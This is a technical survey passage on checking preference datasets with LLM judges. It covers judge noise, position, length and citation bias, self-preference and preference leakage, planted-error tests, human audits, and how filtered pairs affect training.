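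For realistic values of d and s, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, is a useful source. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, and each judge scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60. The average gap between the two answers to a task was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single score per answer would then put a typical pair in the right order only 59% or 66% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 54 or 15 scores per answer. ("Right" here means the order of the judge's own long-run averages, which may not be the order of true quality.)

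The gap between chosen and rejected responses can be small in ordinary preference data too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had 12 judges score 5,000 pairs from the public Tülu collection. Chosen responses often scored above 8 out of 10, but two judges gave even the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8.

Near-duplicates have one advantage in this model. If the judge makes a mistake about the topic, it will probably make the same mistake on both responses. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared error and leaves only the independent part. If the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls from s × √2 to s, and P for a gap of s rises from 76% to 84%.

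Averaging doesn't remove bias. Suppose the chosen response is 0.4 points better, but the judge consistently gives the rejected one 0.6 points too many because of its phrasing. On average, the judge then scores the rejected response 0.2 points higher. With a noise of 0.6, a single score per response gives the right order 41% of the time, and an average of 16 gives it only 17% of the time. Averaging also doesn't help a judge that overlooks the changed digit in the shoe example, because its average scores for the two responses are the same, however much the digit matters to the shopper.

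### What happens when a judge compares the same pair again

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) builds chains of answers meant to improve at each step. A language model revises an answer and then, as judge, compares the revision with the previous version. If it prefers the revision, it tries to improve that too, for up to ten rounds. Otherwise, the chain ends and the last revision is discarded. The order of the answers therefore comes from the judge, which accepted every step.

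Cayir and colleagues then had the judge compare neighbouring answers ten more times, with their positions shuffled. It agreed with its earlier verdict 100% of the time on the first revision, but agreement fell to 80% within four revisions. Agreement was close to 50%, about the level of guessing, on the comparison that ended the chain, between the last accepted answer and the discarded revision.

This also affects the answers that stay in the data. If the answers have stopped improving and the judge has a 50% chance of accepting each further revision, a chain gains one meaningless step on average before it ends. In the finished dataset, that step looks the same as a real improvement.

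The 100% agreement on the first step doesn't prove that the first revision was better, because the same model wrote it and judged it. The experiment does show that versions further apart are easier to order, since the fifth revision beat the second in 81% of comparisons and the original answer in all of them. Widely spaced versions are therefore the better choice for triples taken from such a chain. The judge also seems necessary. When the model revised its answers without any check, the number of revisions was a poor guide to quality, and the fifth revision beat the second only 33% of the time.

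Yagubyan ran a similar test on competing answers from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to the 29 tasks. The answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, though they were not near-duplicates. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, and on average 13.6% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict on that pair.

Rates varied widely around the average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 8 of the 29 pairs exceeded 20% for each judge. One pair reached 56%, which is possible because ties counted as a third verdict. The verdict was therefore fairly stable for most pairs but close to a coin flip for a minority. Verdicts were less stable on coding, writing and reasoning tasks than on knowledge questions.

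The order of the answers was random in each comparison, so the 13.6% reflects both noise and position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a rate of about 50%, even though its own choices weren't random. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

### Do judges notice small edits?

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still miss an error. Testing for missed errors requires pairs whose better response is known from a source other than the judge.

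Older judges did badly on subtle differences. NVIDIA's 2024 Nemotron-4 report compared an LLM judge with a reward model on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench with responses that are hard to tell apart. The LLM judge's accuracy was 0.54 and the reward model's was 0.87. Some of the rejected responses in Chat-Hard are polished answers that depart from the instruction, so not all of the pairs are near-duplicates.

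Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, made harder pairs from 350 questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because both came from the same model, their style gave few clues about which was correct. The paper reports that GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing when judging these pairs.

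That result is less bad than it sounds if "random guessing" means 50%. Conflicting verdicts in the two orders counted as wrong, so coin-flipping would score only 25%. The pairs may also have been unusually hard for GPT-4o because it had written the wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to the shoe example. They edited single statements about scientific results to claim more than the evidence supported. Their example turns "the method may improve performance in this basin" into "the method improves performance in all basins" through several small changes, but each test item contained only one. Three annotators confirmed which edits changed the claim. Seven judges then graded the statements, and the researchers used a cut-off to convert the grades into verdicts.

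| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Extending the claim to another field | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding a word such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Harmless: reordering clauses | 8.4% |
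| Harmless: changing the register | 5.3% |
| Harmless: changing the formatting | 2.9% |

Overall, the judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim sound more certain.

An ordering test would probably detect more than 31.9% of the edits, because a grade can fall without crossing the cut-off. The annotators also had an easier task, since they saw both versions of a statement together while the judges graded one at a time. Still, the judges missed most of the edits even though they were asked specifically whether the claim went beyond its evidence.

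Judges do much better when they see both versions and the difference is a missing step. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) paired two answers to each of 100 questions that require facts from several articles. Both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but one gave the whole chain of evidence, while the other left out or weakened a link and displayed its sources more prominently. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it almost every time. In 50 financial calculations where one answer skipped an intermediate step, GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek V4-Flash preferred the complete answer in 88% to 98% of comparisons, as long as the prompt wasn't too strict.

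These results are hard to compare directly with those of Chen and colleagues because the edits and judges differ as well as the format. But they fit Landesberg's finding that GPT-5 could tell most responses apart in direct comparison even when their separate scores tied.

### Bad labels on minimal pairs

Researchers validating preference data also need the judge to reject wrong labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on grammar benchmarks. A minimal pair is two sentences with one small difference, only one of which should be acceptable, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". Native speakers didn't support the benchmarks' labels for which sentence was acceptable on 19 of 348 English pairs and 112 of 1,693 Quebec French pairs.

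When language models had to choose the acceptable sentence, they almost always chose the one labeled acceptable in the benchmark. They found only 9% to 20% of the pairs with unsupported labels, while a single human judge found 47%. On the English pairs, a panel of models disagreed with 1.7% of the labels, although 5.5% were unsupported.

The panel's agreement of about 98% would look like an excellent ordering rate. But the previous section's formula for relating that rate to the share of correct labels assumes that the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect labels, which is far from true on these pairs. Suppose a judge confirms 99% of the correct labels and 85% of the wrong ones. If 5.5% of the labels are wrong, its ordering rate is 98.2%, which is easy to mistake for the 99% it would get if none were wrong.

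The sentences in these benchmarks are not chat responses, and models may have learned the textbook rules that the benchmark authors applied. A dataset maker could face a similar problem, though, if the judge shares their assumptions about what counts as an error.

The models did somewhat better when they were shown the intended label and asked instead whether native speakers would agree with it. They found 28% to 40% of the bad English labels, but more of their objections were to labels that were fine.

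### Swapping, repeating and rewording

Judging a pair in both orders exposes verdicts that depend on position. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) applied this test to search results, using passages that people had graded for relevance. About 24% to 45% of comparisons ended in ties, mostly because the verdict changed with the order. When the judges gave the same verdict twice, they were usually right, and they rarely preferred the worse passage both times. Their stated confidence didn't help identify errors, since it was almost the same for correct and incorrect verdicts.

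These passages were not near-duplicates, so the share of ties in preference data could well be different. The result still suggests that a verdict is somewhat trustworthy if it stays the same when the order is swapped, but that requiring this consistency produces many ties.

Repeating the comparison in the same order would not resolve many of those ties. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), judges compared each pair four times, using two prompts and both orders, and some pairs ended with two votes for each candidate. In a "position tie", the judge picked the candidate in the same position all four times. In a "mixed tie", the judge picked one candidate in both orders with one prompt and the other candidate in both orders with the other prompt. If order had no effect, the two patterns would be about equally common. A Qwen judge at temperature 0 produced 909 position ties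 and 19 mixed ties, so position explains nearly all of them.

The wording of the prompt also causes errors that repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal. *JudgeSense* (2026) ran each item twice with one prompt and twice with a reworded version. Rewording changed the verdicts more than repetition did, especially when the judge gave ratings. In Yagubyan's experiment, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

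Researchers who run eight comparisons per pair should therefore spread them over four wordings and both orders instead of sending the same prompt eight times. They also need a rule for combining the verdicts, such as counting a pair as correctly ordered only if at least seven of the eight favour the chosen response. A judge that guesses would pass a paraphrase pair only 3.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single comparison. A judge that is right 90% of the time on a pair with a real difference would pass that pair 81% of the time. Both figures assume independent verdicts, which is optimistic because calls to the same model tend to repeat the same errors.

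The closest pairs need many repeated comparisons. Yagubyan found that the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average, but the 15 least stable tasks needed more than 50 verdicts to reach that level. Running a few comparisons on every pair, then more only on pairs with divided verdicts, takes fewer judge calls than repeating every comparison equally often.

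### Telling the judge what to ignore

A judge can also err by picking a winner when neither answer is better. Zhao and colleagues took 200 pairs of identical answers and added source labels and similar decoration to one answer in each pair. GPT-5.5 preferred the decorated answer 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. Telling the judge to ignore citations changed most of these verdicts to ties.

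But stricter instructions also led judges to declare ties when one answer was missing a step. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude preferred the complete answer in 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 79.0%, and nearly all the others were ties. With the strictest prompt, a stress test that required ties, Claude and DeepSeek preferred the complete answer in between 11% and 15% of comparisons, and GPT-5.5 in 2%. The judges still recognised clear errors with at least 93% accuracy.

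The prompts cause much of the problem here. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, so a judge that puts correctness first can reasonably rate them equal. As with the train answers, the instructions have to name the kind of difference the data's makers intended.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting the task into two calls. In the first call, a model removes the citations and records each answer's conclusion, how complete and specific its reasoning is, and any missing or unsupported steps. In the second, the judge compares these records. With this method, five judges preferred the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons. The method cost five to six times as much as a single call, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The record lists missing steps, so much of the judging may already happen in the first call, and any mistake there carries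 over to the second.

### Asking about the difference

Researchers can ask whether the two responses differ on a specific point instead of which is better overall. Yamamoto and Kawahara do this with a factual-agreement score. The judge, GPT-5 mini, receives the question and both responses and rates how closely the responses agree, from 0 to 1. It must ignore format, length and level of detail. A 1 means exactly the same factual answer, 0.7 to 0.9 the same core answer with minor differences, 0.3 to 0.6 a partial overlap, and 0.2 or less a different or wrong answer. If the score is below 0.5, the rejected response counts as factually wrong.

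For the shoe example, the paraphrase should score 1 and the response with the 90-day deadline should score close to 0. The response that leaves out the receipt is harder to score. A judge might treat the omission as a minor detail and give it 0.8, although it is the difference the pair is meant to test. It would be better to ask the judge whether both responses give the same deadline and conditions.

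In a second version of the score, the judge also gets the document that the question came from, and rates how accurate the rejected response is according to that document. Here the document does the job of a reference answer. The results for 26,291 multiple-choice pairs were quite different in the two versions:

| Score | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or higher | 89.2% | 57.6% |
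| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.4% | 17.0% |
| Below 0.3 | 9.4% | 25.4% |
| Share counted as wrong (below 0.5) | about 11% | about 33% |

About 36% of the pairs that looked nearly equivalent without the document fell below 0.7 when it was included. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute this to errors in nuance, causes and characters that a judge can't detect from the two responses alone.

Besides adding the document, the researchers told the judge in the second prompt to consider key terms and nuances, and they multiplied its rating by a factor based on exact wording. They measured the share of each response made up of runs of three or more words copied from the document. If the share is 10% for the rejected response and 20% for the chosen one, the factor is 0.5, and a rating of 0.9 becomes 0.45. A correct answer in the model's own words can then count as wrong. This may help against vague answers, but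 it is a flaw in a test that should recognise paraphrases. No human annotators checked the scores, so it is unclear which version is more accurate.

A factual agreement score also doesn't rank the responses. In the version without the document, a low score means that the responses disagree, and either could be correct. To validate an order, researchers need a second question, such as which response matches the shop's policy. Even a correct answer to that question doesn't establish which response is better overall, because the one with the right deadline could be worse in another way, such as being rude to the shopper.

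### Using known pairs to interpret ties

Some pairs will still tie after these precautions. Researchers can estimate how many of the tied pairs have no real difference by running the judge on two sets of control pairs that resemble the data. One set contains paraphrases that people have checked, and the other contains small edits that definitely make a response worse. The judge's tie rates on the two sets show how often it declares a tie when it should and when it shouldn't.

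Suppose the judge ties on 90% of the paraphrases, on 40% of the harmful edits and on 60% of the pairs in the dataset. If u is the share of dataset pairs without a real difference, then

0.6 = 0.9 × u + 0.4 × (1 − u)

which gives u = 0.4. About 40% of the pairs would have no real difference, and the judge would be missing a real one in another 24%, which is 40% of the remaining 60%.

With 100 control pairs of each kind and 500 pairs from the dataset, the estimate of u has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The estimate also depends on how closely the controls match the data, since a judge may notice a wrong digit far more often than a missing "may". Both control sets are necessary because a judge that always declares a tie is right on every paraphrase but also ties on every harmful edit. The equation then holds for any value of u, so the judge's ties can't be used to estimate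 it.

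## Could the judge agree with the intended order for the wrong reasons?

A judge can put responses in the intended order without assessing their quality. If the chosen responses are usually longer, have more headings or resemble the judge's own writing, a judge biased toward that trait will confirm the order on most prompts, even where the chosen response is no better. Repeating the judgment or swapping the responses' positions doesn't expose this bias.

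### A length rule with the same ordering rate

Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 850 of 1,000 pairs, and a judge puts 850 pairs in the intended order. A program that always picks the response with more words would also get 850 right. The ordering rate alone is therefore no evidence that the judge considered anything except length.

The match doesn't prove that the judge relied on length, either. Longer answers may really be better, for example because they include steps that a weaker model left out, and a careful judge would then agree with the program on most pairs. The 150 pairs with a shorter chosen response are more informative. Here are three invented judges with the same ordering rate:

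| Judge | Right when chosen is longer (850 pairs) | Right when chosen is shorter (150 pairs) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 100 points |
| B | 782 (92%) | 68 (45%) | 47 points |
| C | 722 (85%) | 128 (85%) | 0 points |

Judge A does exactly what the program does, while judge C is equally accurate whichever response is longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a paper on judges that take images as well as text, measures length bias by the difference in the last column.

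A large difference can also come from bad labels. If a large model wrote the chosen responses and they are normally the longer ones, the 150 exceptions may be pairs where it stopped before finishing the answer. The intended order would then be wrong more often on those pairs, and a good judge would disagree with it. Reading some of them would help show whether the labels or the judge caused the difference.

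One control is to balance the data. If researchers kept all 150 exceptions and a random 150 of the other pairs, the length rule would score only 50%, judge B would drop to about 69%, and judge C would stay at 85%. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* did this for how informative the answers were. In the original data, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, so a rule that always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68%. The judges were more than 65% accurate on that data, but their accuracy fell to slightly above chance when the researchers removed pairs until the 32% share rose to 50%.

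Another control is to measure the ordering rate only on pairs of nearly equal length. Pairs sampled from a single model are often close in length without any selection. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the correct answers average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561. When each pair has one response from a large model and one from a small model, pairs of similar length may be scarce and unusual, so their ordering rate may not apply to the rest of the data.

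The same tests work for anything a program can count, such as headings, bullet points or citations. If the best simple rule matches the intended order on 55% of pairs and the judge matches it on 85%, the judge must disagree with the rule on at least 30% of pairs, so the rule can't explain the result. If a rule scores close to the judge, as the word-based model does in Lyu and Thompson's study, the judge may or may not be relying on the same features.

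### Which features sway which judges

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of people and four open judges on pairs of answers to scientific questions. All the answers cited sources. The study used 12,249 comparisons from the SciArena dataset and 169 from ResearchQA. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead on one feature, such as length, grew by one standard deviation, with the other features held constant.

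On ResearchQA, extra length raised a response's chance of winning by 9.1 percentage points with the Llama judge, 11.2 with Gemma and 5.9 with Qwen. It had no significant effect with Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge responses. Length affected people's choices more than any judge's, raising a response's chance of winning by 21.4 points. On SciArena, length had no significant effect on people's choices, but Gemma and Qwen still strongly preferred longer answers. So a judge's preference for length can match people's preferences on one dataset and be a bias on another.

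Skywork penalized citations the most. On SciArena, having more citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork, 2.1 with Llama and 3.5 with people, and had no significant effect with the other two judges. Researchers who switched to Skywork to avoid length bias would get a strong bias against citations instead. If the rejected responses in their data cited more sources than the chosen ones, the ordering rate would rise for that reason alone.

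Instructions only weakly control these preferences. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias, at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues found that telling judges to ignore citations changed most verdicts, but the two answers in that experiment differed only in decoration.

These estimates are correlations, and a longer answer may win because of some other merit. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they changed one response's reference list but not its text. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that response by 5.9 to 20.1 points, although the judges could not look up any of the sources. For every judge, wrong years in the past lowered preference more than years in the future, which would be strange if the judges were checking whether the references were real, since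 future years are obviously impossible.

### When the judge wrote the responses

A model shows self-preference if it rates its own text above other text that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) used fine-tuning to raise or lower models' ability to recognise their own text, and found that self-preference grew in proportion to that ability.

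Self-preference can inflate the ordering rate if the judge wrote the chosen responses and another model wrote the rejected ones. It is hard to measure because a strong model should prefer its own answers to a weak model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements could therefore count a model as biased for preferring its own answers even when they were better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes that many studies drew the judges and the models they judged from the same pool, so each judge assessed a different set of competitors, which obscured the cause of the bias.

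Giving the same pairs to a judge that wrote neither response can help detect self-preference. Suppose model A wrote the chosen responses and agrees with the intended order on 90% of pairs, while an unrelated judge agrees on 80%. The gap could come from self-preference, or A could be the better judge. Math problems with an answer key can separate these explanations. If A often prefers its own wrong answers to another model's correct ones, and the unrelated judge doesn't make the same mistake on those pairs, the gap is probably due to self-preference.

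When a model judges two responses that it wrote itself, a preference for its own style can't favour either one. But it may still have an advantage over other judges. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this with pairs of conversations about reference documents. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations in each pair and planted a single flaw in one. The researchers ranked 21 judges by how well they identified the flaws, and GPT-5.5 came second. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

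The second ranking used only 107 pairs, so the exact places are uncertain. Tang and colleagues call the effect self-preference, but a model may also be better at recognising the kind of flaw it would write itself. Either way, the model that inserted the errors into a dataset is likely to have a higher ordering rate on it than an equally capable model that did not.

### When the judge is related to the writer

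Using a different model as the judge may not be enough if that model is related to the writer. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied how a judge's preferences reach other models through training data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

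The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above the average of 50%, or 20% of that average. The score is the average of this 20% and the same calculation for Gemini's student. The table shows the scores for two kinds of student, averaged over two benchmarks.

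| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If both judges were equally biased toward their own students, a score of 23.6% would mean that each student won about 62% of comparisons with its own teacher as the judge and 38% with the other teacher. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge was biased or that both had the same bias toward one student, because the score only measures differences between the two judges.

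For the GPT-4o and Gemini students based on Mistral, the researchers also tested judges that were related to the teachers but not identical to them. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 2.8% with older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro), though part of the second drop may be because the older judges are weaker and noisier. The score was higher, at 19.3% to 22.3%, when the training answers came from a model that had itself learned from the judge's answers. Model names may not reveal such a relationship, because developers often don't disclose what they trained on.

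These scores measure the win rates of trained students, not how many pairs in a preference dataset a related judge would get wrong. The models are from 2024 or earlier. But the same mechanism could affect a dataset check if the chosen responses came from a model trained on the judge's output and the rejected ones did not. The effect was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones.

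Asking the judge whether it recognises the text is no safeguard. GPT-4o and Gemini did about as well as guessing when asked to pick out their own students' answers. Yet the answers did carry traces of their origin, because a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written each answer was right 82.4% of the time.

Some of those traces are superficial. The GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed. But paraphrasing didn't help in a second experiment by Li and colleagues, which used human labels to measure how much more often a GPT-4 judge wrongly favoured related models than other models. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.7 with paraphrased answers and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting the judge's output using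 a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. Rewriting can also repair or introduce errors, so using a judge from another family is a simpler first step.

### Planted pairs with a misleading cue

Another way to test a judge is to plant pairs in which the worse response has the feature the judge is suspected of favoring. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged them with a program that cut sentences from the end, shuffled sentences, changed numbers, removed names or repeated sentences as padding. Only the padding made the worse answer longer.

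The judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%), a difference of only 7 errors. Across all five kinds of damage, its accuracy was 83.5% in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili, swapping the two answers left the verdict unchanged in only 48% of pairs. Planted pairs therefore have to be in the same languages as the data.

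A judge that rejects repeated sentences, which are easy to spot, may still favor fluent filler. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a subtler test, in which researchers reword one response to make it longer without adding information. However, rewording can also change the response's style or fluency.

Researchers could take 100 chosen responses from a preference dataset and make two worse versions of each. Both versions contain the same factual error, but one is as long as the original and the other has extra sentences. If the judge prefers the original to the first version 90% of the time and to the second only 60% of the time, the extra length is outweighing an error the judge can detect.

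Tang and colleagues tested more directly whether judges were right for the right reason. A judge got credit only if it correctly named the better conversation, the turn that contained the flaw and the type of flaw, such as a contradiction or an invented answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest and the small open model gpt-oss-20b lowest. The weakest judges tended to label many kinds of flaws as evasive answers. In a separate test, judges scored the conversations in 100 pairs from 1 to 10. Gemini scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, while the gap for the three weakest judges was less than 1 point.

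Makers of preference data who edit errors into good answers know where each error is, so they can check whether the judge's explanation names it. Suppose the rejected answer gives the wrong arrival time for a train. If the judge prefers the chosen answer because it is "clearer", the explanation doesn't show that the judge detected the error. A program can count such cases separately by checking each explanation for the planted error. An explanation may not reflect what decided the verdict, but one that names the wrong fault is a warning that the judge may have agreed with the intended order for the wrong reason.

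Planted pairs need checking too, because the intended flaw may be missing. For example, a program that changes numbers does nothing to an answer that contains no numbers. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether each flaw was present, in the right turn, and the only flaw, and kept 821 of 1,200 pairs. They then removed pairs on which all the judges had agreed and inspected 120 of the remaining 703 themselves. They marked 17 of the 120 as ambiguous or wrongly labelled, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. Some of the 17 may still have had the correct conversation labelled as better, since a pair could be marked ambiguous just because its type of flaw was unclear.

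### What a second judge adds

A second judge can show which results depend on the choice of judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used three models to score how strongly responses agreed with the user, on a scale from 0 to 6. These scores measure agreeableness rather than quality.

On 14,201 pairs that all three models had scored, each model gave tied scores to between 40% and 46%. Any two models agreed on the outcome (first response higher, second higher or tie) for 54% to 61% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

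kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance would give about 35% agreement here, so the kappas were only 0.29 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Despite this, all three models judged people's preferred responses to be more agreeable overall. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

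| Dataset | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

So an average over thousands of pairs can be stable even if the verdicts on individual pairs aren't. Judges like these could support a distribution test, but filters based on different judges would remove quite different pairs.

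Another simple baseline is to always pick the response that Gemini 3 Flash scored as more agreeable. With ties counted as half, this would match people's choices on about 55% of HH-RLHF pairs, so agreeableness could explain only a small part of a high ordering rate on that dataset.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence if they share a bias. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 15% of pairs. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about 0.3% of pairs. If all the errors came from a shared preference for long answers, they would be wrong on the same 15% and agree perfectly. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the highest kappa was between the two Gemini models, though that could have causes other than a shared bias. A second judge should come from a different model family, and comparing the judges separately on pairs where the chosen response is shorter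 can help reveal a shared preference for length.

Changing the judge may also work better than changing its prompt. Tang and colleagues tried four revised prompts with Claude Opus 4.7, and none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6 with the original prompt.

### What people should check

The judge that labelled Banerjee and colleagues' data was about 90% self-consistent, but self-consistency doesn't measure agreement with people. The researchers measured human agreement only for a different judge, which graded the trained models. That judge agreed with two human annotators on 72% and 76% of helpfulness comparisons, and on 78% and 66% of summarization comparisons.

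The annotators, two of the paper's authors, agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons, so the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. They rated 50 comparisons per task, so the margin of error is about 12 points.

An audit of a preference dataset has to include pairs that passed the ordering test. Inspecting only the failures can reveal good labels that the judge rejected, but not bad labels that it confirmed because of length or style. Researchers can estimate the overall share of correct labels from a random sample, then add pairs from the groups most likely to contain errors: ties, pairs on which two judges disagree, and pairs with a shorter chosen response.

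If people check a larger share of the failed pairs than of the passed ones, the results need to be weighted by group size. Say 850 of 1,000 pairs passed and 150 failed, and people check 100 from each group. They confirm the intended order in 90 of the passes and 40 of the failures. The simple average is 65%, but passes make up 85% of the data, so the estimate for the whole dataset is 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 40%, or 82.5%. The checkers should see the two responses in random order, without the label or the judge's verdict.

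Sometimes more than one verdict is reasonable. One train traveller might prefer a short answer and another a detailed one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that forcing raters to pick one option hides this. Two raters may both think that "first is better" and "tie" are defensible, yet one picks "first is better" and the other picks "tie". The data then shows a disagreement that doesn't exist. They propose letting raters select every option they consider reasonable.

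The researchers tested the consequences in simulations and in a case study that compared five judge models on toxic comments. The judge selected by the usual agreement measures could perform 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Performance here meant how often the judge agreed with people on whether a comment was toxic. The original raters had made forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater would also have accepted another option. The size of the loss depends on that assumption, and the judges rated toxicity rather than response quality.

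In the simulations, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. One rating per item worked as well as three when the options covered every combination a rater might want, such as a "maybe" option for items where both "yes" and "no" were reasonable. For preference pairs, an audit could have three people mark every verdict they find reasonable: chosen is better, rejected is better, or tie.

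Suppose all three raters accept a tie for one pair, two also accept that the chosen response is better, and nobody accepts the reverse. Under a majority rule, the judge is wrong only if it prefers the rejected response. The intended order is defensible, but it has less support than in a pair where all three accept only "chosen is better". If a majority accepts all three verdicts, the judge can't be wrong, and counting such pairs as successes would inflate its accuracy. It is therefore best to report the judge's accuracy separately for pairs with a single reasonable verdict, along with their share of the sample.

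## Does data that passes the check train better models?

Data that passes the check probably trains better models, but the gain in most experiments is only a few points and is hard to attribute to the check alone. A more direct experiment would split a dataset by the ordering test and train one copy of the same model on pairs that passed, one on pairs that failed, and one on a random sample of both.

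The three training sets need to be the same size, because more data usually helps, and to have the same mix of tasks. If the judge fails mostly maths pairs, a model trained on the rest may get worse at maths because it saw less of it. Filtering is worthwhile if the model trained on passing pairs beats the one trained on the random sample. A fourth copy of the model could train on the failed pairs with their labels reversed. If the judge was right about those pairs, the reversed labels should produce a better model than the original ones.

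The judge that ran the check shouldn't also grade the trained models. A bias toward long answers, for example, would affect both the selection of pairs and the grades. Tests with an answer key avoid this problem.

### Pairs that two reward models agree on

Yin and Shi (2026) use a similar design in *From Individual to Common*. They had GPT-4o answer about 10,000 open-ended prompts twice, so neither response was intended to be better. Two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, then scored both responses and agreed on the better one in about 63% of pairs. If we treat one reward model as the labeller and the other as the checker, the roughly 6,300 pairs on which they agreed are the ones that passed the check.

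The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on several versions of the data, using a method closely related to DPO. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks in which a judge model compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The judge was a Qwen model that was not used to label the data. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
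|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Agreed pairs | 52.2 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| Agreed pairs, labels reversed | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Equally large set, Skywork's labels | 47.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| Equally large set, ArmoRM's labels | 49.8 | 54.1 | 52.0 |
| All pairs, Skywork's labels | 48.2 | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| All pairs, ArmoRM's labels | 49.3 | 60.0 | 54.7 |
| All pairs, random labels on disputed ones | 51.2 | 58.0 | 54.6 |
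| All pairs, random labels | 43.0 | 49.7 | 46.4 |

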